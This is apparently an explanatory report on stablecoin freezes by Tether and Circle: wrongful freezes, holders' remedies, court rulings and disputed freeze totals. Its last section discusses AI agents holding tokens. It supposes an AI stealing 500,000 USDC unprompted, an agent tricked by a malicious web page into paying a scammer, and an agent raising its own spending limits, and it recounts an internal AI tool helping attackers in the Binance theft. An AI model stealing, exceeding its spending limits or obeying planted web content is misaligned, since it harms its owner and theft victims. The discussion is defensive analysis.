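| 9 October 2026 | Tether | The vaults of THORChain, a service for exchanging assets between blockchains | Hours; Tether lifted it |

Circle blocked the 16 addresses because of a civil lawsuit in a New York federal court. The court sealed the case, so the public can't see who is suing whom or why. AMLBot identified the owners of several wallets as online casinos, currency brokers and payment processors, with thousands of transactions a day between them. None was under sanctions. AMLBot also attributed one of the unlabelled addresses to a licensed exchange.

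Another unlabelled address was a contract belonging to the DFINITY Foundation, which develops the Internet Computer blockchain. The contract is part of a bridge. It holds the USDC that backs ckUSDC, a matching token on the Internet Computer, and pays out USDC to people who want to exchange their ckUSDC back. The contract could no longer pay anyone after Circle blacklisted it.

Users learned that Circle had blacklisted ckBridge's Ethereum address when their money failed to arrive. In *ckBridge Ethereum Address Blacklisted by Circle*, a thread on DFINITY's developer forum, someone reported that every withdrawal to Ethereum had been failing for more than 32 hours. The USDC didn't reach Ethereum, and the ckUSDC wasn't returned. The ledger showed the error "account is blacklisted". A DFINITY developer confirmed the cause and said the foundation would contact Circle, which suggests that Circle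 hadn't contacted the foundation.

AMLBot has a plausible theory of how the contract got onto the list, but it is a guess because the plaintiff's evidence is under seal. Tracing software often groups addresses by how money moves between them. If one of the businesses in the lawsuit used the bridge, the ledger would show a connection between its wallet and the bridge's contract, as it would for everyone else who used the bridge. Anyone who looked up the contract's address would have found it in DFINITY's public documentation.

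Circle unfroze the first wallet on 25 March. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026) reports that the gambling site Goated.com regained access to 130,966 USDC. *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze* (Basu, 2026) reports that Circle had released five of the 16 wallets by 28 March. People on the DFINITY forum soon wrote as if the bridge were working again.

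ZachXBT, who drew public attention to the freeze, called it possibly the most incompetent in more than five years of investigations, and blamed Circle's decision to "outsource your freezing decisions to literally any random federal judge". ZachXBT also complains that Circle is too slow to freeze stolen money. In both cases Circle left the judgement to somebody else. A court order protects holders only if the judge or the issuer examines the list of addresses, and here neither seems to have done so closely enough. Circle's policy lets it object to orders that cover pooled funds, so it had grounds to object to at least one of the 16.

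### Zama's pool

Zama makes software that hides how much money people hold on a blockchain. Its users deposit USDC in a contract and receive an equal amount of a token called cUSDC, whose balances are encrypted. The contract holds everyone's USDC at one address.

On 11 May 2026, someone deposited about $12.5 million. Zama (2026) says the deposit passed its usual screening with no sanctions flags. The product was new and nearly empty, so this depositor held more than 99% of the pool.

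The money was at the centre of a dispute over Overnight Finance, a blockchain investment project. The Block's *Court-ordered Circle freeze traps $12.6 million in Zama cUSDC contract* (2026) sets out both sides. Three funds that hold the project's OVN token accuse the project's creator, Maxim Ermilov, of diverting more than $15 million from a shared treasury just before a vote to pay the treasury out to holders reached a majority. Ermilov says that the wallets held mostly personal or team funds and that the holders had no right to force a payout. He said that using Zama was a way to hide balances from the public, because criminals have been kidnapping people who own crypto.

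The funds sued on 28 May. The next day, Judge P. Casey Pitts directed Circle to block the USDC and set a hearing for Monday 1 June. Circle carried out the order early on Saturday UTC. By then, the judge had heard only from the plaintiffs. Nobody had warned Zama, which wasn't a party to the case.

The other depositors had less than 1% of the pool, or at most about $126,000. The plaintiffs had anticipated this and told the court they were prepared to advance money to unrelated people whose funds were frozen. That offer makes the order look less careless than the one in March, though those people still had to come forward and ask.

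Zama's lawyers worked through the weekend, and the judge lifted the freeze at Monday's hearing. Zama says the court found the freeze unwarranted. The funds' lawsuit against Ermilov continues.

Zama has since promised to copy the issuer's blacklist into its own records. If Circle freezes an address, Zama's software will automatically freeze the cUSDC at that address and leave everyone else's alone. This is a sensible fix for a service that keeps a separate balance for each user, provided courts and issuers know about it. It also means that Circle's freezes will still apply to individuals who use Zama for privacy.

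Tether blocked THORChain's vaults, which also pool many people's assets, but unblocked them within hours. An issuer that freezes tokens without a court order can also unfreeze them without one. But if a court has ordered Circle to block an address, Circle needs the court's permission to unblock it, even if the block was a mistake.

### Forty-two million dollars and a $30,000 scam

Natthawat Kasamvilas and Nutthawat Rukthammachalern ran a business in Bangkok that arranged trips for high-spending casino customers. On 30 October 2025, Tether froze ten of their Ethereum addresses in two and a half minutes. The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says* confirmed the timing from the blockchain. The seizure warrant that their complaint cites is dated 19 February 2026, 112 days after the freeze.

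The most detailed account of the court papers comes from theleahfiles, a Substack writer who is very hostile to Tether and relies on the plaintiffs' version. According to this account, an agent of US Homeland Security Investigations was looking into a romance scam that had cost one victim about $30,000. The agent traced the money to other Thai nationals' wallets, then asked Tether to freeze the two businessmen's wallets as well. Their lawyers say the agent's sworn statement doesn't link any of the victim's money to their clients.

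When Kasamvilas asked Tether what had happened, the company gave him the agent's name and said it had no further information. In May 2026 the two men travelled to the United States with lawyers to meet the agency, apparently without result. On 31 July they asked a court in North Carolina to order the return of the funds, and on 31 August they sued Tether in New York. Nobody had charged them with a crime. Tether called their case baseless.

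The frozen sum is about 1,400 times what the scam victim lost, so the scam alone can't justify the freeze. Investigators may have undisclosed evidence about the rest of the money, and they persuaded a judge to sign a warrant in February. But they had 112 days to get the warrant while the tokens were already frozen, and during that time the two men had no order they could contest. If investigators had needed a warrant before the freeze, they would have had to get it sooner or risk the men moving the money.

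### Telling the errors apart

These freezes went wrong, or may have gone wrong, in different ways, so evidence that clears up one kind of error may be useless against another.

| Kind of error | How it shows itself | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | Payments fail at a business with no part in the case | Proof of who controls the address |
| Tainted payment received innocently | The ledger shows a real path from the crime to the address | Proof of what the holder gave in exchange |
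| Shared contract | Many unconnected people suddenly can't withdraw | Records of who owns which part of the pool |
| Request that no court has tested | The freeze is older than any order, and the issuer refers the holder to an agency | A hearing before a judge |

One freeze can involve several of these errors. DFINITY's bridge was the wrong address to freeze, and it was also a shared contract. If the Thai businessmen are right, Tether froze the wrong address in their case and did so on an untested request.

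A tainted payment is the hardest to recognise from outside, because the ledger looks the same whether the recipient is a launderer or a shopkeeper. Suppose Ana sold a car for 6,000 USDT that a dealer had received from a scammer. Tracing software would correctly link the money to the scam, but it would have no record of the car sale. Because an issuer can only freeze a whole address, Ana would also lose access to any savings she kept there, however large. After the Binance theft, Daodu warned that not all the frozen wallets belonged to the hackers, and that anyone who received tainted funds could have their wallet frozen.

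A claim of innocence may also be false. In April 2025 Tether froze $44.7 million of USDT in eight wallets at the request of a local police department in Bulgaria. DL News' *Tether froze $44m in crypto for the Bulgarian police* reports that Riverstone Consultancy, a Houston firm, sued to get the money back, saying it controlled the wallets for a client it didn't name. ZachXBT found that the tokens were several payments away from fraudulent investment schemes and that the firm often moved funds back and forth between blockchains. Riverstone's lawyer didn't answer questions about where the money had come from, though an honest holder would have good reason to answer them.

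Conduit's case looks more like a freeze on the wrong address. The firm says that $2.76 million of its own money has been frozen since September 2025. It also says that Tether referred it to the Brazilian police, and that the police had never targeted its address. Tether disputes this. If Conduit is right, someone made an error between the police file and the blacklist, and neither Tether nor the police thought they were responsible for finding it.

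### Challenging a freeze without an account

Most people get USDT from an exchange or another holder. They have never signed anything with Tether, and it has no file on them. EMM Legal sets out what they can do if their tokens are frozen.

The holder first has to find out where the freeze came from. The ledger shows whether and when Tether blacklisted the address, but not who asked for the freeze. Tether may name an agency if the holder writes to it, as it did for Kasamvilas. The holder then has to gather the address's transaction history, invoices and contracts, the identities of the people who paid, and every message from Tether or the police. Ana would look for the bill of sale, the car's registration papers and her messages with the buyer.

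With that evidence, the holder can ask Tether to lift the freeze. EMM Legal advises proving where the money came from, what it was for and who ultimately owns it. The holder should also show that the address was connected to suspicious money but was not used in the crime. If the police requested the freeze, the holder has to give them the same evidence, because Tether is unlikely to overrule an open investigation. If the police are foreign, it may also help to contact the authorities in the holder's own country.

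Holders tend to get stuck at this point. According to the lawsuit, Tether sent Riverstone to the Bulgarian police, who ignored its inquiries. The agency that Kasamvilas contacted gave no substantive answer. Tether regards the request as the agency's business, and the agency doesn't control the blacklist, so each can send the holder to the other.

As a last resort, the holder can go to court to claim ownership of the tokens and ask for an urgent order forbidding Tether to destroy them. The order may be more pressing, because once Tether destroys the tokens, the holder can no longer win them back and can only claim compensation, which EMM Legal considers materially harder to argue.

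Riverstone's lawsuit accuses Tether of conversion, which means wrongfully taking control of someone else's property, and of unjust enrichment from the interest. It also argues that a Bulgarian police department can't send a request directly to a foreign company, because treaties require such requests to go through a central authority. A ruling that accepted this last argument would affect much of Tether's work, since the company deals directly with police forces in dozens of countries.

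The lawsuits over USDT described here involve at least $2.76 million each. Hiring lawyers in New York makes sense for sums like that, but not for Ana's 6,000. Small holders like her depend almost entirely on Tether or the police reading their emails.

Holders of USDC have a somewhat clearer route. Circle usually acts on a court order, which a judge can undo, and Zama reached a judge within three days. The owners of the 16 addresses that Circle blocked in March had a harder time because that order was under seal. After that freeze, Taylor Monahan, the researcher who alerted Tether to the Binance theft seven months later, said Circle's system had "no recourse". That is an overstatement, since Circle released five wallets within a week, but public embarrassment seems to have done more to get them released than any formal procedure.

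### What courts have decided

Most court rulings have been about whether Circle must block an address or keep it blocked, and they haven't been consistent. In 2025 a New York judge ordered a freeze of more than $57 million linked to the crypto token Libra while buyers pursued claims that its promoters had misled them (Keely, 2025, *Milei-Promoted Crypto Token Buyers Get $57.6M Freeze*). But a New Jersey court refused to make Circle block USDC in a dispute over another project, Hector DAO. Newton AC/DC Fund, later one of the plaintiffs in the Zama case, had asked for that block.

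The Defiant's *US Court Lifts Circle Freeze on Zama's $12.5M cUSDC Contract* calls Zama's release the first time litigation has undone a court-ordered block of a whole contract in a private dispute. It concludes that the owners of such contracts and their depositors now have standing to be heard, and that keeping a freeze in place requires more than obtaining one. Both would be good rules, but one judge's decision at an emergency hearing doesn't bind other judges. Zama was also unusually well placed, because it could show that it wasn't involved in the dispute, it had lawyers available over a weekend, and the judge had already scheduled a hearing.

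A court can also direct its order at the person instead of the issuer. In an earlier dispute over a project called Spartacus, Judge Victor Marrero barred the defendant, Wei Wu, from moving $35 million of crypto anywhere in the world. An order like this doesn't freeze strangers' money, but it works only if the defendant obeys, and Wu never appeared in court. Plaintiffs will therefore prefer an order that Circle can enforce.

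Much less law addresses whether an issuer owes anything to a holder whose tokens it has wrongly frozen. Santi noted in early November 2026 that no judge had yet ruled on the claims of Conduit or the Thai businessmen. Riverstone's case went to Judge Marrero, according to Law360's *Riverstone Consultancy Inc. v. Tether Holdings Limited et al* (2025). The Thai case may be the more useful test, because the dates of the freeze and the warrant are public. A court would not have to decide whether the two men are innocent before deciding whether Tether may keep a holder's tokens frozen for 112 days on an agent's word.

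### Acting first, and for how long

Issuers argue for freezing tokens before asking questions because a warning would let the holder move them. Tether said the Thai lawsuit interferes with its "important work with global law enforcement", and it can point to cases like Binance, where a few minutes were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Circle, by contrast, says it carries out decisions that others make. Neither defence justifies making a holder wait months for a reason, since frozen tokens can't be moved.

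Critics such as Santi accept that issuers should freeze stolen money quickly. They object to freezes with no judge, no binding deadline and no accounting for the interest. Under a 72-hour limit, for example, Homeland Security would have had to go to a judge by 2 November 2025 or release the Thai businessmen's tokens. Tether answered Kasamvilas's inquiry that day, so the two men could have learned what they were accused of while they still had time to respond.

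The Multichain case is the best argument against a simple deadline. Prosecutors never found the hackers, so a deadline for charging somebody would have returned the money to the thieves. The judge should therefore ask whether there is good evidence that the tokens are stolen, which doesn't require knowing who stole them. Multichain could have met that test within days of the theft. By the plaintiffs' account, the agent who froze the Thai businessmen's wallets might not have met it.

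Issuers often don't know who is behind an address, but they can still notify that person of a freeze. In the Spartacus case, the plaintiff served legal papers on Wu by email, through the chat service Discord, and by sending a digital token to Wu's address. Tether could send a token to every address it freezes, with the name of the agency, a case number and the date by which a judge will review the freeze. Police could ask Tether to delay the message during a delicate stage of an investigation, although the holder will usually discover the freeze when they next try to make a payment. For someone like Ana, who can't afford to sue, knowing which agency to contact and when a judge will review the freeze would be more useful than a right to damages in New York.

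## How much has been frozen

By 26 July 2026, Tether's blacklists on Ethereum and Tron contained 9,597 addresses, and BlockSec put the value frozen there at $5.69 billion. Circle had frozen roughly $110 million in all. Then, on the night of the Binance theft, Tether froze more USDT than in the first half of the year, and Circle froze more than seven times as much USDC as it had from 2023 through 2025.

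Tether doesn't publish its reasons for individual freezes, and it gives only occasional round figures for the total. More detailed figures come from outsiders who add up the freezes recorded on public ledgers. Their totals differ by billions of dollars, largely because they count different things.

### How to count a freeze

A researcher can calculate the total by collecting the blacklist events on each blockchain, looking up how many tokens each address held when the freeze took effect, and adding up the balances. Releases and deletions also leave events, so the researcher can subtract those amounts.

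Two careful people can do all this and still disagree. Suppose Tether blacklists four addresses in March:

| Address | USDT when frozen | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | A stranger pays in another 50 |
| B | 300 | Tether lifts the freeze in May |
| C | 200 | Tether destroys the tokens in June |
| D | 0 | Nothing |

In December, Dora wants to know how much Tether froze during the year. She adds up the balances on the day of each freeze and gets 1,000 USDT at four addresses. Emil wants to know how much is frozen now. He finds three addresses on the current blacklist, with balances that add up to 550 USDT. C is still one of them, because destroying an address's tokens doesn't take it off the list. Somebody who starts with Dora's total and subtracts only the release gets 700 USDT. Nobody has made a mistake, but a newspaper could print any of the three figures as the amount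 Tether has frozen.

Researchers also have to decide which freezes to count. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, collected every blacklisting on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025 and found 2,418 USDT addresses and 341 USDC addresses. They excluded addresses that the issuer later released, addresses that had never held the token, and shared services such as large exchanges' deposit addresses. They also excluded freezes that Tether made to recover lost money. If someone sends USDT to an address that nobody can use, Tether can blacklist the address, destroy the tokens and reissue them. Such recoveries account for nearly $25 million of the destroyed USDT.

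After filtering, 1,990 USDT addresses and 123 USDC addresses remained. The filters suit a study of how holders try to escape freezes, but they removed 18% of Tether's blocked addresses and 64% of Circle's, so 123 is well below the total number Circle had blocked on Ethereum.

### The totals for USDT

An often-cited academic estimate is that more than $4 billion of USDT and more than $1 billion of USDC have been frozen. It comes from *Are crypto anti-money laundering policies effective?* (Griffin, Mei and Wang, 2025), as cited in *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026). Tether put its own total at $4.2 billion in February 2026.

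| Source | Period | Blockchains | Addresses | USDT frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | November 2017 to August 2025 | Ethereum | 1,990 after filtering | $1.41 billion |
| Griffin's team, cited by Juvinski and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Over $4 billion |
| BlockSec | 2023 to 2025 | Probably Ethereum and Tron | 7,268 | $3.29 billion |
| BlockSec | 2025 | Ethereum and Tron | 4,163 | $1.26 billion |
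| Tether | Up to February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | $4.2 billion |
| BlockSec's tracker, cited by EMM Legal | Twelve months to about mid-2026 | Ethereum and Tron | 4,858 | Over $2.24 billion |
| BlockSec | January to June 2026 | Ethereum and Tron | About 2,463 | About $1.66 billion |
| BlockSec | On 26 July 2026 | Ethereum and Tron | 9,597 | $5.69 billion |

The twelve-month figure is consistent with the much lower one for 2025, because the two periods share only about half a year and the rate of freezing rose. BlockSec's monthly data show 2,539 addresses and $657 million frozen in the second half of 2025. Adding the first half of 2026 gives about 5,000 addresses and $2.3 billion, close to the figures EMM Legal quotes.

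The $5.69 billion is harder to interpret. BlockSec describes it as value the blacklist immobilises, which sounds like the same kind of total as Emil's. But BlockSec's figures for new freezes from 2023 to June 2026 add up to only $4.95 billion, and Tether destroyed $698 million in 2025 alone. The difference could come from older freezes, July's freezes, and payments into addresses Tether had already frozen, or the total could still include destroyed tokens. It's safer to treat the $5.69 billion as an upper estimate of what was frozen that day.

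Tether's own figures are lower. It reported more than $4.4 billion frozen by April 2026, but that covers only freezes made in cooperation with law enforcement. BlockSec counts every blacklisted address, whoever requested the freeze, and its total includes three more months.

#### Where the money is

A small number of addresses hold most of the frozen money. Of the 4,163 addresses that Tether blacklisted in 2025, 275 held at least $1 million each and together accounted for 75% of the frozen value, while 1,404 were empty. The number of blacklisted addresses is therefore a poor guide to the amount of money frozen. In July 2025 Tether blacklisted 1,158 addresses, almost three times as many as in any other month that year, but they held less than the 286 it blacklisted in April.

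Tron's share of newly frozen value rose from 68% in 2025 to about 95% in the first half of 2026. Freezes linked to Venezuela's state oil company and Iran's central bank covered seven Tron addresses and $526 million, nearly a third of all value frozen in those six months. A few government cases explain much of the increase, so it doesn't necessarily mean that criminals abandoned Ethereum.

### Released and destroyed

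BlockSec counted 383 removals from Tether's blacklist in 2025, equal to 9% of the 4,163 addresses blacklisted that year, but gave a removal rate of 3.6%. The lower figure matches the 150 addresses that Tether both blacklisted and released in 2025. Tether also released 231 addresses it had blacklisted in earlier years, which brings the total to 381. The other two removals probably involved a pair of Tron addresses that Tether removed and then blacklisted again, because BlockSec counts each address only once.

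The 3.6% also counts removals only through the end of December, so an address that Tether froze in the middle of that month had two weeks to get off the list. EMM Legal misreads the figure as the share of blacklisted addresses that have "ever" been removed. Of the addresses frozen in 2025 that did get off the list, half were removed within 18 days, but the average time to removal was 55 days and the longest was 278.

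The 231 later releases are about 7% of the 3,105 addresses that Tether blacklisted in 2023 and 2024, though the share is lower if some of the released addresses were blacklisted before 2023. Adding this to the 3.6% suggests that Tether eventually releases between 4% and 11% of the addresses it blacklists. The older Tron data in *Decoding TRON* give a rate of about 6%.

Circle lifts a much larger share of its freezes. Wu and colleagues' first filter removed 102 of the 341 USDC addresses (30%), all of which Circle had later released. This doesn't mean that Circle makes more mistakes, since a court order can expire and a government can reverse its decision. DL News' *Market structure bill risks creating an ‘illicit finance superhighway’ for DeFi* notes that the United States lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, which would have ended Circle's main reason for blocking Tornado Cash's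 addresses.

The figure for destroyed tokens is the most misleading. Tether destroyed $698 million of USDT in 2025, equal to 55.6% of what it froze that year. Many of the destroyed tokens had been frozen in earlier years, so the percentage isn't the share of frozen USDT that Tether eventually destroys. BlockSec first read it that way, and EMM Legal repeats the claim. BlockSec's later guide corrects the mistake and puts the usual wait between a freeze and a reissue at six to eighteen months in civil forfeiture cases.

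Single cases also distort the annual total. In June 2025 Tether destroyed $239 million in 21 deletions, more than a third of the year's total. US prosecutors asked a court that month for about $225 million of USDT from investment scams, which may be largely the same money. BlockSec suggested that Tether couldn't return the June tokens to victims, but wrote in the same report that Tether typically reissues destroyed tokens to victims or the authorities. A high destruction figure may therefore be good for victims.

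### Circle's total before October 2026

Estimates for Circle differ by a factor of about ten:

| Source | Period | USDC frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Up to August 2025, Ethereum only | $108 million |
| BlockSec | 2023 to 2025 | About $109 million |
| ICIJ | Before the Binance theft | At least $119 million |
| Griffin's team, cited by Juvinski and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Over $1 billion |

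The three lower figures agree partly by luck. Wu and colleagues leave out everything that Circle later released. BlockSec counted 372 addresses in three years, more than Wu and colleagues found on Ethereum in the whole history of USDC, so BlockSec probably covers more blockchains. Still, it seems unlikely that all three missed $900 million. Griffin's figure may include more than the balance at the moment of the freeze, such as freezes that Circle later lifted or money that had passed through the addresses earlier. About $110 million is the better estimate of what Circle had frozen by the end of 2025.

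The three addresses that Circle froze after the Multichain hack in 2023 held about $63 million, more than half of BlockSec's total for the three years.

### What one night added

TRM's count for the night of the Binance theft changes both companies' records:

| | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen from 2023 to 2025 | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Frozen on the night of 29 October 2026 | About $1.77 billion | About $825 million |
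| That night as a share of the three years | 54% | About 760% |

Tether was already having a record year before that night in October. Its freezes from the first half of 2026 and that one night total $3.4 billion, more than it froze in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. Circle froze far more that night than it had in total before. From 2023 to 2025 Tether froze 30 times as much as Circle, but that night it froze only about twice as much. Any average that includes October therefore mostly reflects one theft.

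Early reports of the night also show how easy it is to miscount frozen funds. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives two figures for Tether, 1.567 billion from its chief executive and $975.1 million from elsewhere, and calls the difference unresolved. The lower figure probably covers little more than Tether's first freeze, which Novaknown, citing TRM, puts at 971.1 million. The total in AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026) could be mistaken for a third figure, but it is in Singapore dollars and equals US$2.54 billion.

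### Compared with the supply and with crime

Adding the USDT frozen that night to BlockSec's July figure gives a total of about $7.5 billion, or roughly 4% of the $173.55 billion in circulation in late November. The true share is lower if BlockSec's figure includes destroyed tokens, which are no longer in circulation. Circle's frozen total rose that night from about 0.2% to about 1.4% of the $69.14 billion of USDC in circulation. Nearly all holders of either token have therefore never had it frozen, and most of the 4% comes from a few very large balances.

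The frozen amounts also look small next to estimates of criminal use. NASCUS's *Time for a Reckoning on AML and Crypto* (2026), from an association of US state credit union supervisors, quotes Chainalysis' estimate that illicit addresses received $154 billion of crypto in 2025. TRM's estimate is $158 billion, according to Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group. American Action Forum's *sanctions in the stablecoin age* puts TRM's figure for stablecoins alone at almost $141 billion. Tether's freezes in 2025 equal 0.9% of that figure.

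The 0.9% is not the share of criminal money that Tether caught, because these estimates measure payments, and the same tokens can make many payments. If a scammer passes $10,000 through five addresses and Tether freezes it at the fifth, an estimate of illicit flows may count $50,000, while the total frozen rises by only $10,000. The $141 billion also includes tokens from other issuers, which Tether cannot freeze. Much of the growth in 2025 came from sanctioned organisations, whose receipts rose by 694%, by Chainalysis' estimate. Some of them run their own payment networks, so their tokens may change hands very often.

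Estimates of crypto crime are uncertain and tend to rise as investigators identify more addresses. Juvinski and colleagues quote an estimate of $51 billion for 2024, from Chainalysis' 2025 report. A year later, Chainalysis reported that the 2025 figure was 162% higher than the 2024 figure, which implies that it had raised its 2024 estimate to about $59 billion. TRM estimates that illicit payments made up only 2.7% of all crypto inflows in 2025. Even if the true share is twice that, most of the money moving through these tokens is unrelated to crime.

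### Missed money and mistaken freezes

A total for frozen funds includes only what was still at an address when the freeze took effect. If a thief moves $5 million out and Tether then blacklists the empty address, the freeze adds one to the address count and nothing to the dollar total. A third of the addresses that Tether blacklisted in 2025 were empty, and BlockSec estimates that most of the funds had already left 54% of them. In Wu and colleagues' filtered data for Ethereum, 7% of the USDT addresses and 19% of the USDC addresses were empty.

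Most of the gap between 7% and a third must come from Tron. Tether blacklisted 657 Ethereum addresses in 2025, so at least 747 of the 1,404 empty ones were on Tron. Some empty addresses may have been emptied months before anyone suspected them, and others may have been used only to pass money along quickly. An empty address therefore doesn't prove that Tether was slow, and the balance at the time of the freeze doesn't show how much money it failed to catch.

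Calculating the missed share requires knowing the total taken. For the Binance theft, the missed share was 56% by Elliptic's figures, but nobody knows the total taken in the thousands of scams and thefts behind an ordinary year's freezes. A rising total of frozen funds could mean that Tether was acting faster, crime had increased, or Tether had started freezing on weaker evidence.

The totals also leave out money that criminals kept away from USDT and USDC because they feared a freeze. Griffin's team concluded that freezes and enforcement "have been costly to criminals", and DL News reports their finding that monthly volumes at Tornado Cash fell by 60% after the United States sanctioned it. That drop is evidence about sanctions on a service more than about token freezes.

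Wrongful freezes are even harder to estimate, because the totals don't separate them from justified ones. Tether froze $42.4 million at the Thai businessmen's addresses in October 2025. If the businessmen are right, about 29% of the value Tether froze that month was frozen by mistake.

Wu and colleagues tried to match each blocked address with a public reason. Of the 1,990 USDT addresses, they linked 26 to the US sanctions list and 121 to court cases, and another 431 behaved like phishing addresses. That leaves 1,412, or 71%, with no reason an outsider can find. Many of these were presumably frozen for a good reason recorded in a sealed court file or a foreign police report. BlockSec thinks Tether's own monitoring accounts for the largest group of freezes, because there are far more blacklisted addresses than known official requests. This is weak evidence, because one request can cover several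 addresses. Tether processed more than 900 police requests over three years in which it blacklisted 7,268 addresses, and an average of eight addresses per request would account for all of them.

The release rate also doesn't show how often freezes are mistaken. In August 2021 Tether froze 33.4 million USDT stolen from Poly Network, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, and released it to the victim 15 days later, after the thief had returned everything else. That freeze worked as intended, but its release counts as a removal. Ana's 6,000 USDT from selling a car would never appear as a removal if she gave up after two unanswered emails. Tether could make it possible to estimate the error rate, without naming any suspects, by publishing who requested each freeze and whether a court later confirmed it.

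## Could an AI's tokens be found and frozen?

An issuer can freeze an AI's tokens the same way as a person's, because the token contract checks only the address. The hard part is finding the address and a reason to block it. If an AI stole tokens, the victim would report the theft and investigators could trace the tokens, even if they didn't know an AI was the thief. If an AI earned its tokens honestly and answered to nobody, no one would have lost anything, and the issuers' usual grounds for a freeze might not apply.

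Most AIs that hold stablecoins are presumably in neither position. They are agents spending money for an owner who can be held responsible for them. The issuers' rules lead to different results for each of these cases:

| Who controls the tokens | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| An agent spending its owner's money | Same grounds as for the owner | Same grounds as for the owner; can also refuse payments from agent wallets it runs |
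| An AI that has stolen them | Can freeze on a police request or its own analysis | Freezes on a court order, and perhaps at the US government's request |
| An AI that has earned them and has no owner | Could freeze on a police request or its own judgement | Would probably need a court order or a new law |

### Agents that spend their owner's money

An AI agent that buys data and computing time for a business might pay through x402, a protocol for payments between machines, in which a web service quotes a price and the agent's software pays it. Circle says USDC makes up 99.8% of the value paid over x402. This is a marketing figure and covers only one protocol, but if it's roughly right, nearly all the money agents spend this way is in a token Circle can freeze.

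Circle also offers wallets designed for agents. When it launched them, Circle argued that developers had otherwise been pushed toward writing private keys into their code or approving payments by hand. In Circle's wallets the agent never sees the key, and the owner decides how much it can spend. Circle lets owners set three kinds of control:

- Limits on USDC payments per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets none, the limit is 100 USDC a month.
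- Lists of addresses and contracts that the agent may or may not deal with.
- A code sent by email, which the owner must enter to confirm any change to these rules.

Ana might allow 20 USDC per payment, 50 a day, 150 a week and 400 a month. If a malicious web page tricked her agent into paying a scammer, she would lose at most 50 USDC that day. The emailed code is meant to stop anyone else, including the agent, from raising the limits, so Ana shouldn't let the agent read the inbox that receives it.

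Circle also checks each transfer against sanctions before sending it to the blockchain. But Circle applies these checks and limits only to its own agent wallets. If Ana's agent used a private key stored on her computer, Circle's only control would be the blacklist. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) warn that even in Circle's wallets, software errors or network conditions may let an unintended payment through, and that Circle may be unable to enforce a limit when nobody knows the amount in advance.

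In August 2026 Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on customers' accounts. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), Agent OS has no built-in limit on losses, so users have to set limits on a subaccount themselves. Binance would lock the account to stop a runaway agent, since an issuer's freeze would also block other customers.

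Finding the tokens is easy in these cases, because Ana sees the payments, and she and her wallet provider know the address. She rarely needs a freeze, since she can lower the agent's limits or withdraw its access. Circle's terms also let Circle reject or suspend requests from the software that agents use to pay. If the agent has paid a scammer, the address to freeze is the scammer's, and Ana would report the fraud like any other victim.

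If the agent instead spends 300 USDC on useless data, the seller may have done nothing illegal, and neither issuer would have grounds to freeze the money. Circle's terms make Ana responsible for everything the agent does, even without specific instructions from her. Circle "does not distinguish between human-initiated and agent-initiated transactions", so if the agent paid a sanctioned seller, Circle would treat the payment as Ana's.

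The terms call Ana the "Responsible User" and extend her responsibility to any agents that her agent creates. So every agent on Circle's platform has a person who has agreed to be responsible for it. But anyone can receive USDC without using the platform or accepting its terms.

### An AI that has stolen tokens

Suppose an AI takes 500,000 USDC from a trading program without any person telling it to. The program's operators notice the missing money and trace it on the public ledger to a new address. They can ask for a freeze without knowing who or what controls that address. In the Multichain case, a judge kept about $63 million of USDC frozen even though prosecutors had never identified the hackers.

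Theft fits both issuers' existing rules, although Circle would ordinarily want a court order first.

Theft normally requires a person who intended to steal. If an AI took the tokens and no person intended it to, prosecutors might later struggle to prove the crime on which a seizure depends. This probably wouldn't prevent the first freeze, because in the first few hours the theft would look like an ordinary hack. The victim could also sue to recover the tokens as its own property, which doesn't require convicting anyone.

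An AI could steal by exploiting flaws in programs on a blockchain. Even if it were good at finding flaws, it might not make much money, because many of these programs have no exploitable flaw or hold very little, and other attackers are looking for the same flaws.

Criminals already use AI to help them steal. AI played a large role in thefts of more than $600 million in 2026, including the one from Drift, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026). North Korean-linked groups used it to deceive people, fake voices and video, and scan for weaknesses. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the details. People chose the targets, so these thefts don't show what an AI would do with stolen money of its own.

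To freeze the tokens, the issuer would have to act before the AI moved them. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* argues that autonomous agents could shorten the time between a theft and the spread of the money across blockchains. The money from the largest theft so far spread quickly even without such agents.

### AI's part in the Binance theft

Binance published its account of the October 2026 theft on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October they used one of those computers and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that signs Binance's payments.

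The AI tool therefore helped the attackers move from one part of the company to another. *Inside the hour that froze $2.3 billion* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Binance's investigation did not establish that an AI model had planned or carried out the theft on its own. That doesn't rule it out, but a five-month operation that included a video interview with a fake chief executive looks like the work of an organised group of people.

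The speed of the transfers afterwards made some observers suspect AI agents. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Binance hackers using automated laundering 'never seen before'*, reports that Chainalysis considered the automation unprecedented. Elliptic agreed that the laundering was automated, but Radar Digital quotes Tom Robinson, who wrote Elliptic's report, as saying that "nothing we have seen demonstrates an AI agent making decisions". Like a conventional program, the software made transfers at regular intervals and in preset amounts, and it repeated operations that had failed.

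Elliptic's evidence covers only what was running at the time. The ledger would look the same if an AI had written the program beforehand, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

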